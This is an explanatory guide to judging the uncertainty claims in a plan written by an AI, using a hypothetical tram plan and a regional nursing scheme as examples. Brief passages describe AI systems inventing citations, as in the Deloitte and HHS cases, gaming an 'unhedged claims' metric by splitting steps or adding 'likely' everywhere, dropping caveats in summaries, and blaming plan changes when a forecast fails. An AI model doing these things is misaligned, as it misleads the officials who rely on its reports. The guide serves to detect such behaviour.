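An evaluator who reads only a plan's prose is likely to trust it too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer to a question and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer), which users don't normally see.

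The participants' estimates were less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for the participants' estimates and 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey.

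Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence was lowest for bare answers, higher with short explanations of 24 to 34 words, and highest with long ones, which had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. If this carries over to plans, eighty pages of detail will make the tram's figures more convincing without making them easier to judge. A claim table removes the length cue by giving every claim one row. Brevity alone is not enough, though, because people who saw only bare answers were hardly better at spotting the wrong ones.

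Wording about uncertainty strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and in those cases both gaps narrowed. The participants' own answers did not improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to correct the model even when they rightly doubted it. A council that learned the ridership forecast was unreliable would likewise still need a better one from somewhere else.

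The experiments used short questions with known answers and participants without specialist knowledge, and the study does not establish whether the results hold for long texts. A plan also has no single answer whose internal probability anyone could measure. But the experiments give an evaluator good reason to insist on seeing uncertainty beside each claim rather than in a general warning many pages away.

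### Counting claims without uncertainty

One simple measure from the table is the share of key claims with no stated uncertainty. The tram plan has ten key claims: five outcomes and five steps. Two of them, the opening date and the number of trips, have no stated uncertainty, so the share is 20%.

That figure depends heavily on how the evaluator counts. Among the five outcomes alone, the share is 40%, and it rises to 60% if "should" doesn't count as a hedge. An AI could lower the share by dividing its delivery schedule into twenty steps and calling each "90% likely". The evaluator should set the counting rules before reading the plan, and report the shares for outcomes and steps separately.

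Annotators of scientific abstracts ran into the same problem. In *Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation*, 91.9% of the recorded statements about biological events expressed no uncertainty, but many of these were statements nobody would hedge. Among statements that presented an analysis, the share was 54.7%. The annotators also thought that abstracts sound more certain because scientists use them to sell their results. A plan's summary is probably also written to sell the plan, so the evaluator should look for a range in the body of the plan before recording a claim as flat.

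The share is useful for screening, but it doesn't measure overconfidence. A budget needs a single figure, and an author who gives one may know that it is rough. Conversely, the tram's cost counts as a claim with stated uncertainty even though its range is far too narrow, and an AI could reduce the share to zero by adding "likely" to every sentence. A high share is mainly a reason for the evaluator to go back and ask for ranges.

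### Manski's checklist

A plan can also contain certainty that nobody notices because everyone is used to it. Charles Manski, an American economist, calls unwarranted certainty in policy research "incredible certitude". He reasons that conclusions come from data plus assumptions, so an analyst with weak data can always reach an exact answer by making strong enough assumptions, but the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) identifies six practices that produce unwarranted certainty, and each suggests something to look for in the table.

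"Conventional certitude" is a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the health care legislation then before Congress would reduce US deficits by $138bn over ten years. Its 25-page letter gave no range for that figure, though it gave only a "broad range" for the following decade. The *New York Times* reported the $138bn figure without question. An official population forecast in the tram plan might be accepted unquestioned in the same way, so the evaluator should ask what range it should have. Official estimates can include ranges, as in Britain, where departments must give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

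Two exact predictions that contradict each other are "dueling certitudes". In the 1990s the RAND Corporation estimated that cutting US cocaine use by 1% would take an extra $783m of spending on controls in the countries of origin, or $34m on treatment. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that intercepting drugs near their source would cost a few tens of millions a year. Politicians on each side quoted the study that supported their position. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski found that neither study was a sound basis for policy. If the tram's opponents have a report that predicts exactly 11 million trips, the evaluator should find the assumption that separates the forecasts, rather than choose one or average them, and ask for a result under each version of that assumption, such as 20 million trips if parking charges double and 13 million if they don't.

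"Conflating science and advocacy" means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance. Manski's example is Milton Friedman's 1955 case for school vouchers, which cited no evidence on how school funding affects education. Friedman raised several arguments for government-run schools and dismissed them as unproven, which put the whole burden of proof on the case for those schools. A plan makes the same mistake when it dismisses a cheaper bus scheme because nobody has proved that buses would work.

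"Wishful extrapolation" means applying a result to a new setting based on an assumption that doesn't hold. US regulators approve drugs based on trials that typically last two or three years, use volunteers, and often measure something like cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Ordinary patients may respond differently. For the tram, the evaluator should ask where the ridership figure was first observed and how that place differs from this city.

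"Illogical certitude" comes from an error of reasoning. In 1977 the psychologist Hans Eysenck took a finding that genes strongly affect earnings to mean that a British commission on inequality might as well give up. The economist Arthur Goldberger replied that, by the same logic, genetic causes of poor eyesight would make glasses pointless. A more common error is to treat a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. A small survey that found no significant loss of trade during another city's tram works doesn't prove that shops along the planned route will be unharmed.

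"Media overreach" is exaggeration introduced in the reporting. On 28 July 2010 the *New York Times* ran a front-page article on research that valued an outstanding kindergarten teacher at $320,000 a year. The researchers had presented the work the day before, and only their slides were public. An AI that summarizes its own plan can drop caveats in the same way, so the table should note any claim that is stated more confidently in the summary than in the body.

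*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) describes another habit, giving a precise answer about a quantity that doesn't matter. Medical studies often report that a risk factor makes an illness 1.5 times as likely, which is true whether the risk goes from 8% to 12% or from 0.008% to 0.012%. The tram's figure of 20 million trips has the same weakness because it includes trips that people would otherwise have made by bus.

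Some economists defend giving a single figure. One told Manski, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski answers that most people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them, and that policy makers are unlikely to be worse at it. He concedes that better information might not improve the decisions of a divided legislature, where members would use it against each other. Still, a council can adopt a budget of £1.0bn and know the chance of exceeding it.

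### As written, or as things turn out

"The line will carry 20 million trips" might be a forecast of what happens if the city follows the plan exactly, or of what happens once the council has voted for it, allowing for delays, changes and the chance that the city gives up. The passage doesn't make clear which, and the two figures could be far apart.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the city builds the line as planned and it carries 20 million trips, a 25% chance that the city shortens it and it carries 12 million, and a 25% chance that the city abandons it. The average is 13 million trips. The forecast of 20 million could be accurate for the line as planned and still overstate what the council can expect by more than half. The plan also can't have a P80 opening date, one with an 80% chance of being met, because there is a 25% chance that the line never opens.

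The conditional forecast helps to compare two designs, because it leaves out political trouble that would affect either. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates are conditional, since they take a bill as written and compare it with current law. The council needs the broader forecast when it decides whether to spend the money. The evaluator should mark each row of the table as conditional or broader, and ask the AI for both forecasts of the trips, the cost and the opening date.

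An AI whose conditional forecast fails can also usually blame a change to the plan, such as a stop that the council moved. To prevent this, the table should define in advance how much change the forecast allows, for example any route that keeps at least 90% of the planned length and serves the main station. If the plan changes more than that, or the council never adopts it, the conditional forecast doesn't count for or against the AI. The broader forecast can still be checked once the council has voted for the line, because it was supposed to allow for such changes.

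The plan is also inconsistent on this point. It gives each of five necessary steps a one-in-ten chance of failure and still presents the opening date as settled.

### When a model fills in the table

Building the table by hand takes days for a long plan, but a model can draft it in minutes. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) similarly uses one model to split another's answer into separate assertions and rate how decisively the answer states each one.

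The dangerous errors are those that don't show in the finished table. A model may drop the word "likely", supply a date that isn't in the plan, count passengers instead of trips, or turn "if the grant arrives, work will start in March" into "work will start in March". It may also miss a key claim. Asking it to turn hedges into percentages adds another error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models interpreted probability words much as people do, except that their own beliefs about the statement distorted the number. A model that expects trams to reduce traffic might read "likely" as 85% in a tram plan and as 70% in a plan for a car park. The model should copy the hedge, and the conversion should use a fixed scale.

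Requiring an exact quotation in every row catches many of the other errors. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the plan, and a person can compare them with the rest of the row. Quotations can't reveal claims that the table leaves out, so a second reader has to make another table from the plan without seeing the first.

The overlap between the two tables gives a rough estimate of how many key claims both readers missed. Suppose the model lists 12 key claims and a human reader lists 10, with 8 in common. The model found 8 of the human's 10, or 80%. If it finds 80% of all key claims, there are about 15 in total (12 divided by 0.8). The two readers found 14 between them, so about one is still missing. This assumes the readers miss claims independently. Two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same claims, which would make the estimate too low. The second reader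 should therefore be a person, or at least a different model.

The readers should also compare how they classified the claims, using a measure that accounts for chance agreement. Suppose each marks 90 of 100 claims as flat and 10 as hedged, and they agree on 86. Two people who assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been. Here that is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. The readers agree on only three of the hedged claims, so which claims are listed as lacking uncertainty would depend on who classified them.

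This check is still needed even if a model has shown high agreement with people on an easier task. When Steyvers and colleagues had a model mark trivia answers, it agreed with human markers on 97% of questions, but the typical answer was two words long and the model was given the correct one, whereas a plan has no answer key. If two readers disagree about a row, a third person should reread the plan's wording. If the wording supports both readings, the AI should rewrite the claim.

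## Checking the evidence behind the plan

Once the claim table shows which study the plan cites for each key claim, the evaluator has to work out how much certainty those studies justify. It makes sense to start with the quickest check, whether the source exists, and then to check in order whether it contains what the plan attributes to it, whether its design could support the claim, and whether the result applies to this place and at this scale. Looking up a source takes minutes, while judging whether a result will carry over to a new place can take weeks, so ruling out a source early saves a lot of work.

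Suppose the tram plan cites a single article about a tram in another city to support its claim that the line will cut car traffic into the centre by 10%. That article has to pass all four checks before it justifies much confidence in the figure.

### Finding the source

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page staffing plan for its health service, which the consulting firm Deloitte had written for nearly $1.6m. The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that at least four of the plan's citations were to papers that did not exist or appeared not to. The plan cited one of these papers to support its claim that payments to recruit and keep staff save money in the long run. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis and never had the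 financial data for one. The plan cited another to support its claim that recruiting locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author of that paper, said it "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

Deloitte responded four days after the report. According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm said that AI "was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". Deloitte thus confirmed that it used AI for some citations, but did not identify which ones. AI very likely invented the false ones, but this is not confirmed. A Deloitte report that the Australian government published in July 2025 also cited papers that did not exist. Paoli (2025) notes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar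 report* that the firm had to refund part of the fee, and that the corrected version disclosed the use of an AI model.

Less is known about AI's part in a similar American case. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Programmes had to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how the body functions when healthy. On 19 August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), blocked the policy while the lawsuit continues. The judge remarked that the department's notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". One of the plaintiffs' lawyers had said in a sworn statement that five of the seven cited articles could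 not be found as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

The judge inferred the use of AI from the kind of error and made no finding about who or what wrote the citations. The ruling was preliminary, and the citations were only a small part of it. The judge had several other objections, including that the conditions were vague and that the department had not explained its change of policy.

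A careless check can pass a false citation. One citation in the Canadian plan linked to a real page on the website of the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, but the article there was about something else. The journal's owner confirmed that it had never published the cited article. A program that tests only whether links work would have passed the citation, and a search for the authors' names would have found real researchers in the right field. The title, authors, journal and year all have to match the same document. If a search finds nothing, the source may still be an obscure local report, so the evaluator should ask for a copy or write to a named author, as The Independent did.

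### What a false citation shows

A claim with a false citation may still be true. The Canadian plan cited the missing respiratory therapy article for the statement that the pandemic had increased therapists' workload and stress, which hardly anyone would dispute. The problem is that the plan presented the claim as supported by research that did not exist. The evaluator should enter "no source" in the claim table and give the claim only as much confidence as it would deserve without the citation. The workload claim may still deserve a lot, but the claim that retention payments save money deserves much less because it depends on financial data that MacLeod's team never had.

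Deloitte said that correcting the citations would not affect the report's findings. If that is true, the findings never depended on the cited papers, and the province needs to know what they did depend on. Replacement sources also need extra care, because an AI that has already written that local recruitment saves money will tend to find a paper that agrees when it searches for support. The evaluator should ask for the best evidence on the question, including studies that found no saving.

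Sometimes a plan's own text gives reason to doubt its evidence. By law, three-quarters of the American grant money was for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". Yet the department mentioned a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide" in its notice. Even without looking up any articles, a reader could have asked how programmes in a subject that was hardly being taught had been rigorously evaluated.

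### Reading the source

A cited article can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes the articles that the American department may have meant to cite. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the notices cited it for a claim about how adolescents make decisions about sex. Another reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility, and the notices cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

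The evaluator should find the passage that supports the claim, copy it into the claim table, and check whether the passage and the claim match in quantity, population and strength of wording. The tram article might report 10% fewer cars on the street with the tracks, while the plan promises 10% fewer cars entering the whole centre. These figures could differ because some drivers may have moved to the next street.

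A summary can easily change how strongly a claim is worded. According to Crosscheck's own summary, a federal judge found that the citations "do not exist", but the judge wrote only that some of the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims. A plan that relied on the news story would cite a real source but overstate the ruling.

Sources also change between versions. A 2020 working paper on nudges (small changes such as reminder letters and simpler forms) concluded that publication bias could explain the whole difference between two sets of results. The version published in 2022 put the share at about 70%. An AI that cites the working paper could quote it accurately and still overstate the published finding.

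Reading sources takes much longer than looking them up, so the evaluator may have to read every source behind a key claim but only a random sample of the rest. Finding no misrepresented sources in a sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If 26 of a plan's 200 citations misrepresent their source, a random sample of 20 will include none of those 26 about one time in twenty.

### What the design can support

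The right study design depends on the claim. A passenger count is enough to show how many trips another city's tram carried, but a claim that the tram reduced car traffic needs a comparison with what would have happened without it. If the cited article compares traffic before and after the opening, and the city also doubled its parking charges that year, the article can't show how much of the 10% reduction was due to the tram. Similar streets in a city without a new tram would give a better comparison, although someone would still have to argue that the streets were alike.

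Randomized trials solve this problem by assigning people to the programme by chance, but a small trial can still mislead. Researchers describe a trial's sensitivity by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that would have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. In DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the working paper version of *RCTs to Scale*, the median nudge in academic journals was tested on 484 people, with a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 percentage points.

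That figure implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, the typical size of the error due to chance. A result has to reach about 4.4 points to count as significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect is 2 points, any significant increase the trial finds will be more than twice the true effect. When researchers and journals favour significant results, the published trials will mostly be those in which chance inflated the estimate. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials with no significant result had about a 10% chance of being written up and published.

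### From published trials to government programmes

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measures how far selective publication can mislead a planner. It compares the effects of nudges reported in academic journals with those found in 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. The units kept records of every trial, whatever the result, so selective publication could not distort their average.

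| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Take-up is the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccine. A government that based its plan on the journals would have expected about six times the effect the units achieved.

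Selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounts for about 5 of the 7.3 points (roughly 70%) between the average effect of nudges in academic journals and the average for government units. The journal average was therefore too high even for the settings where the academics worked, and a loss of effect at scale is not the main explanation for the gap. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. Academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

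The discount should therefore depend on where the evidence came from. A small published trial with a barely significant result needs a large discount, while a large trial needs a smaller one, particularly if its researchers registered their method in advance and would have published any result.

Nudges are also unusually easy to scale, since sending a million letters is much like sending a thousand. But a health programme that relied on a dozen carefully chosen nurses in its trial may need hundreds for a region, and may have to hire them from the hospitals it is supposed to relieve. The nudge data contain no example of this kind of problem.

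People who knew the published research still made the error. Before seeing the results, forecasters predicted a median effect of 4 points for the government units, nearly three times the actual average. People who ran nudges for a living did much better, with a median prediction of 1.95 points. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) found that recent models forecast trial results fairly well, although an AI that learned from journals might be expected to repeat the error.

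### The same programme in different places

Even an accurate result from one place may be a poor guide to another. The economist Eva Vivalt collected evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, such as school meals, bed nets and small loans. *Generalisability*, by Collins, summarizes the published findings, which drew on 635 papers and 15,024 estimates. A result from one study correctly predicted whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the size of the effect was likely to be wrong by about 249%.

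Some programmes were far more predictable than others. In slides for *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) reported from an earlier version of the analysis that the direction of an effect was predicted correctly 67% of the time overall. The rate was at least 90% for only a few combinations of programme and outcome, including bed nets and malaria, and cash payments to families and school enrolment. It was only slightly above 50% for most outcomes of small loans and financial education, possibly in part because their average effects were close to zero, where a small difference is enough to change the direction.

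Sampling error, which comes from studying a limited number of people, made up only 9% of the variation, so larger trials would not have made the results agree. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) reports in its published abstract that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for sample size. Most large plans take a programme that enthusiasts ran as a trial and hand it to a public body.

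These studies come from poorer countries, and the results of a home-nursing scheme in a rich country may vary less. But a plan that applies one trial's result to a new place without widening the range of expected results assumes that they won't vary at all, and that assumption needs justification.

### From one trial to a whole region

Suppose an AI writes a plan for a regional health service. It cites a trial in one town in which nurses visited patients with chronic lung disease at home. Hospital admissions fell by 10% compared with the control group, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The plan forecasts a 10% cut across the whole region, with an 80% interval of 8% to 12%.

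That interval is too narrow even for the town where the trial took place. An 80% interval extends about 1.28 standard errors on each side, so the trial alone gives 10 ± 3.8, or 6.2% to 13.8%. The AI may have simply added and subtracted a fifth of the estimate, which would not reflect the trial's precision.

To extend the result to the region, the evaluator needs a model of how effects differ between places. Vivalt uses the standard random-effects model:

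y = μ + η + ε

Here y is a trial's result, μ is the average true effect across all settings, η is the amount by which this setting's true effect differs from that average, and ε is the trial's sampling error. The standard deviation of η is τ, and the standard deviation of ε is the trial's standard error, σ.

The region's true effect is μ plus its own η. If the evaluator predicts this effect from the town's result, μ cancels out, and the prediction error consists of the region's η, the town's η and the town's ε. When these are independent, their variances add up to 2τ² + σ². The variation between settings counts twice because the town may have been unusually favourable and the region may be unusually unfavourable.

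Suppose earlier trials of similar schemes suggest that τ is 5 percentage points. The 80% interval for the region is then

10 ± 1.28 × √(2 × 5² + 3²) = 10 ± 9.8

or 0.2% to 19.8%. That is almost five times as wide as the plan's interval.

If those earlier trials exist, the evaluator should also use their results. Suppose there are eight trials including the cited one, each with a standard error of 3 points, and their average effect is 6%. The random-effects prediction interval for a new setting is

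μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where μ̂ is the average across the trials and SE is the standard error of that average. Here SE is √((5² + 3²)/8), or about 2.1 points. The multiplier t replaces 1.28 because τ is itself only an estimate. It comes from Student's t distribution, commonly with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are trials, and for eight trials it is 1.44. The interval is 6 ± 7.8, or −1.8% to 13.8%, so it includes a small rise in admissions.

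Suppose the programme is worth its cost only if admissions fall by at least 5%. The four ranges then have very different implications:

| Basis of the forecast | Central estimate | 80% interval | Chance of a cut below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's plan | 10% | 8% to 12% | Under 0.1% |
| The trial's standard error alone | 10% | 6.2% to 13.8% | 5% |
| The trial and variation between settings | 10% | 0.2% to 19.8% | 26% |
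| All eight trials | 6% | −1.8% to 13.8% | 43% |

The last row also shows the effect of the AI's choice of evidence. The AI cited a trial with a better result than the average of the eight, which raised the central estimate from 6% to 10%. An evaluator who only widened the range around 10% would correct the overprecision but not the optimism bias.

A plan may cite all eight trials and still give the wrong interval. Reviews that combine trials usually report a confidence interval for the average effect across settings, which here would be about 3% to 9% at the 80% level. That interval narrows as researchers add trials. The prediction interval for one new place extends at least 1.28τ on each side, or 6.4 points here, however many trials there are. If an AI gives the interval for the average as its forecast for the region, its range will be less than half as wide as it should be.

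None of these intervals accounts for problems that didn't occur in any of the trials. If all eight schemes were small, their results don't show what happens when a region tries to hire several hundred nurses at once. This gap should be taken seriously because few of the Medicare innovation centre's schemes saved money, and fewer still were expanded.

### When the correction goes too far

An evaluator can also make a range too wide or a central estimate too low. The prediction interval above treats the region as a single new setting, but a region contains many towns, and some of their differences will cancel out. If the region had ten equally large towns whose effects varied independently, τ² would be divided by ten and the interval would narrow to about 2.3% to 9.7%. In practice the towns would share managers, funding rules and a shortage of nurses, so the right width is between those two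 widths.

τ can also be too large for the plan because the trials tested different programmes. If some of the eight trials tested weekly visits and others a monthly phone call, part of the variation reflects differences between the programmes, and a plan for weekly visits need not allow for all of it. Vivalt's slides give a rough idea of how much accounting for such details can reduce τ². Across 36 studies of cash payments and school enrolment, the most useful single characteristic reduced it by only about a fifth. Across nine studies of deworming and children's weight, the reduction was two-thirds, but with so few studies, the best of several candidate characteristics may fit well by chance.

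Vivalt's figure of 9% for sampling error also doesn't transfer to other trials, such as the nursing trial, because it depends on how large the trials were as well as on how much the true effects varied. With the nursing trial's standard error of 3 points, it would imply a τ of about 9.5 points, nearly double the value from the similar schemes. An evaluator with no similar schemes to draw on should try several values of τ and see whether the decision changes.

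The drop from 8.7 to 1.4 points shouldn't be treated as a general rule either. Applying the same ratio to the nursing trial would shrink a 10% cut to 1.6%, even if that trial was large, registered in advance and free of the selective publication that explains most of the drop. DellaVigna and Linos add in their working paper that 1.4 points is probably a lower bound for what behavioural science can achieve. The government units could rarely change default options, which tend to have larger effects. The figure also averages every version the units tested, whereas an agency can adopt the best one, and later programmes can build on what worked.

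If the interval is still too wide for a decision, the region can run its own trial of the programme in a representative group of its towns. If that trial had the same standard error of 3 points, combining its result with the eight earlier trials would narrow the 80% interval from about 7.8 points on each side to about 3.4.

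## Comparing the plan with similar past projects

Reference-class forecasting predicts a new project's outcome from the distribution of outcomes in a set of similar completed projects, called the reference class. This helps with problems that checking a plan's evidence claim by claim can miss because no study covers them, such as a contractor's bankruptcy or a new council that changes the route. Completed projects ran into problems of this kind, and their final costs include them, so the forecaster doesn't need to list what might go wrong.

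*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) divides the method into three steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects large enough for statistics but similar enough for a fair comparison. The second step is to work out how far each project's outcome differed from its estimate, and the third is to place the new project in the distribution of those differences. An evaluator can then read P50 and P80 from the distribution and see where the plan's own range falls.

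### The tram among 355 rail projects

The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) provides a ready-made class for the tram. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote it for the Department for Transport, using 355 light, conventional, urban and high-speed rail projects from around the world, with dates from 1964 to 2011. For each project it calculated

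overrun = actual cost / estimated cost − 1

after removing inflation. The estimates exclude contingency, the money that planners set aside for problems. The uplift is the percentage to add to a new estimate to reach a chosen point in the distribution. If 80% of past projects overran by 60% or less, the P80 uplift is 60%.

Uplifts depend on when the planners made the estimate. A large British public project goes through a strategic outline business case, an outline business case and a full business case, after which the government decides whether to build. Applied to the tram's £1.0bn, the rail uplifts give these figures:

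| Stage of the estimate | P50 | Mean | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline | £1.19bn | £1.56bn | £2.21bn |
| Outline | £1.19bn | £1.33bn | £1.77bn |
| Full | £1.19bn | £1.30bn | £1.60bn |

The AI's plan is a first proposal, so the top row is the closest match. The P80 in that row is twice the £1.10bn at the top of the AI's range.

P50 is the same at all three stages. The consultants say this is because planners seldom change the early estimate of a typical project by much, while a minority of projects undergo large changes of scope that raise the top of the distribution. The early-stage figures need some caution, though. The P80 uplift rises by 17 percentage points from the full to the outline stage, and by another 44 from there to the strategic outline. The increases are identical for roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings, which suggests that the consultants applied one adjustment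 to all of them instead of measuring early rail estimates separately. The £2.21bn is therefore less certain than the £1.60bn.

The evaluator also has to check whether the AI's £1.0bn already includes contingency. If £100m of it is contingency, the uplift applies to the other £0.9bn, and P80 at the earliest stage falls to £1.99bn.

The first practical use of the method was also for a tram. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255m and added 25% for contingency and optimism bias, making about £320m. According to Flyvbjerg, Arup instead applied uplifts of 40% for P50 and 57% for P80, based on the 46 rail projects then available, which gave £357m and £400m. Arup warned that even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts came from estimates made at the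 decision to build and the Edinburgh line had not yet reached the outline stage.

### Where the plan's upper bound falls

The top of the AI's 80% interval is its P90. To test it, the evaluator finds the percentage of past projects that overran by no more than 10%. If the AI's range is right and the tram is a typical rail project, that percentage should be about 90%.

The consultants published the full distribution only as a graph, but their tables give enough for an estimate. About seven in ten rail projects went over budget, so an overrun of zero is at about P30. The median overrun of 19% is P50. On a straight line between those points, an overrun of 10% is at

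30 + 20 × (10 / 19) ≈ 40

The plan's upper bound is therefore at about P40 instead of P90, though rounding in "seven in ten" could put it anywhere between P38 and P43. About 60% of past rail projects exceeded that bound, while the AI gives the tram only a 10% chance of exceeding it. The AI's whole interval would have contained at most 40% of past outcomes, since some of the projects below its upper bound were also below its lower bound.

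Part of this gap comes from optimism bias, because the central estimate is also too low. To isolate overprecision, the evaluator can raise the whole interval by 19%, which puts its centre at the class median and makes it run from £1.13bn to £1.31bn. The new top is 31% above the AI's original estimate, and an overrun of 31% is at about P59 for projects at the full business case. Correcting the central estimate therefore closes less than half of the gap between P40 and P90, and the rest is due to overprecision.

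The AI may have learned the 10% margin from conventional estimates rather than from any evidence about trams. The consultants note that such estimates often include a fixed contingency of 10%, a figure they consider arbitrary.

The tram could still be less likely to go over budget than most rail projects, but the AI would need strong evidence for that. Based on the reference class, the odds of an overrun above 10% are 60 to 40, while the AI's estimate is 10 to 90. To justify the difference, the evidence would have to be 13.5 times as likely to appear in a project that stays within the 10% limit as in one that exceeds it. A promise of "rigorous cost control" doesn't help, because nearly every plan contains one. A signed fixed-price contract for most of the work would be much stronger evidence.

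### The opening date and the number of trips

The same test works for other rows of the claim table, such as the opening date. Among 133 rail projects, the median delay was 20% of the planned time, and the P80 delay was 61%. The tram is planned to take five years from the decision to build, so these delays would extend it to six years at P50 and just over eight at P80. About six in ten projects finished late, so based on this class, the tram has roughly a 40% chance of opening by the AI's date.

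The forecast of trips does worse in this comparison. The consultants compared actual with predicted passenger numbers in the early years of 132 rail projects. The median project carried 30% fewer passengers than forecast, and one in five fell short by 64% or more. If the tram follows the same pattern, it has about an even chance of reaching the 14 million trips that would make it worth building, and a one-in-five chance of 7.2 million or fewer.

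British rail projects did better, with a median shortfall of 4% and one in five falling short by 36% or more. On those figures, the chance of fewer than 14 million trips is about one in four. But there were only 14 British projects, and the consultants recommended using the international class. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

The class of past projects can't be used to check the claim that fares will cover running costs, because the consultants' tables give the mean overrun in railways' running costs as 1% in one place and 70% in another.

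### No single right class

The choice of class matters because every project belongs to many. The tram is a rail project, a British project, a street excavation and perhaps the first line its owner has built. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. Statistics alone can't solve it, but an evaluator can find out how much the choice affects the answer. Here are three classes, all at the full business case:

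| Class | Projects | Tram's P50 | Tram's P80 | Where £1.10bn falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail worldwide, 2020 data | 355 | £1.19bn | £1.60bn | About P40 |
| Rail worldwide, 2004 data | 46 | £1.40bn | £1.57bn | Below P50 |
| British rail, 2020 data | 18 | £1.12bn | £1.68bn | About P48 |

Both worldwide classes are defensible. Their P80s differ by only £30m, but their P50s differ by £210m. A council that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget can therefore use either, while one that budgets at P50 has to choose between them. £1.10bn isn't close to P90 in any of the three classes, so the finding of overprecision holds whichever class is used.

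The British class falls short of the consultants' own minimum of 20 projects. In a random sample of 18, the natural estimate of P80 is the fourth-largest overrun. This value has an 80% chance of lying between the true P67 and P90. With 355 projects, the corresponding range is P77 to P83.

A large reference class may contain projects that are unlike the plan. The rail class, for example, combines street trams with high-speed lines. The consultants found no significant difference in cost overruns between regions, or between bridges and tunnels, but they don't describe a test comparing trams with high-speed lines. A test can also miss a real difference when one group is small, so finding no significant difference between 18 British projects and the rest (p = 0.85) is weak evidence that the country makes no difference.

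Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate when the researchers matched more characteristics, but also less reliable because fewer projects were left to compare. Other researchers keep a broad class and give more weight to the most similar projects. Early results are promising, but few people have tested the method on real plans.

### How well the method works

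The UK government has required adjustments of this kind since 2003. In the current Green Book, updated in February 2026, it tells officials to adjust explicitly for optimism bias by raising estimates of costs and durations and lowering estimates of benefits. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* contains adjustment percentages for generic types of project, for use when no better data is available.

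Transport has its own guidance, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), which sets out four steps: identify the type of project, identify its stage, apply the uplift, and test other uplifts. The uplifts are based on mean overruns, so a first proposal for a rail line gets a 56% uplift, which would bring the tram to £1.56bn. Promoters may use a lower figure if they have evidence for it, and a particularly novel scheme may need a higher one. The department has since replaced this edition, so anyone preparing a real bid should consult the latest version.

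*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) tested whether the British policy had worked. It covers 39 British and 68 American transport projects that cost over $100m, won approval after 2003 and finished before 2019. The British planners had used reference classes, while the Americans had used Monte Carlo simulation, which builds up a range for the total from ranges for its parts. British costs exceeded budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% in a study from before the policy. Of the British projects, 62% finished within budgets that were meant to have a 50% chance of being enough. Only 53% of the American projects finished within budget, although their budgets were meant to have a 70% chance of being enough.

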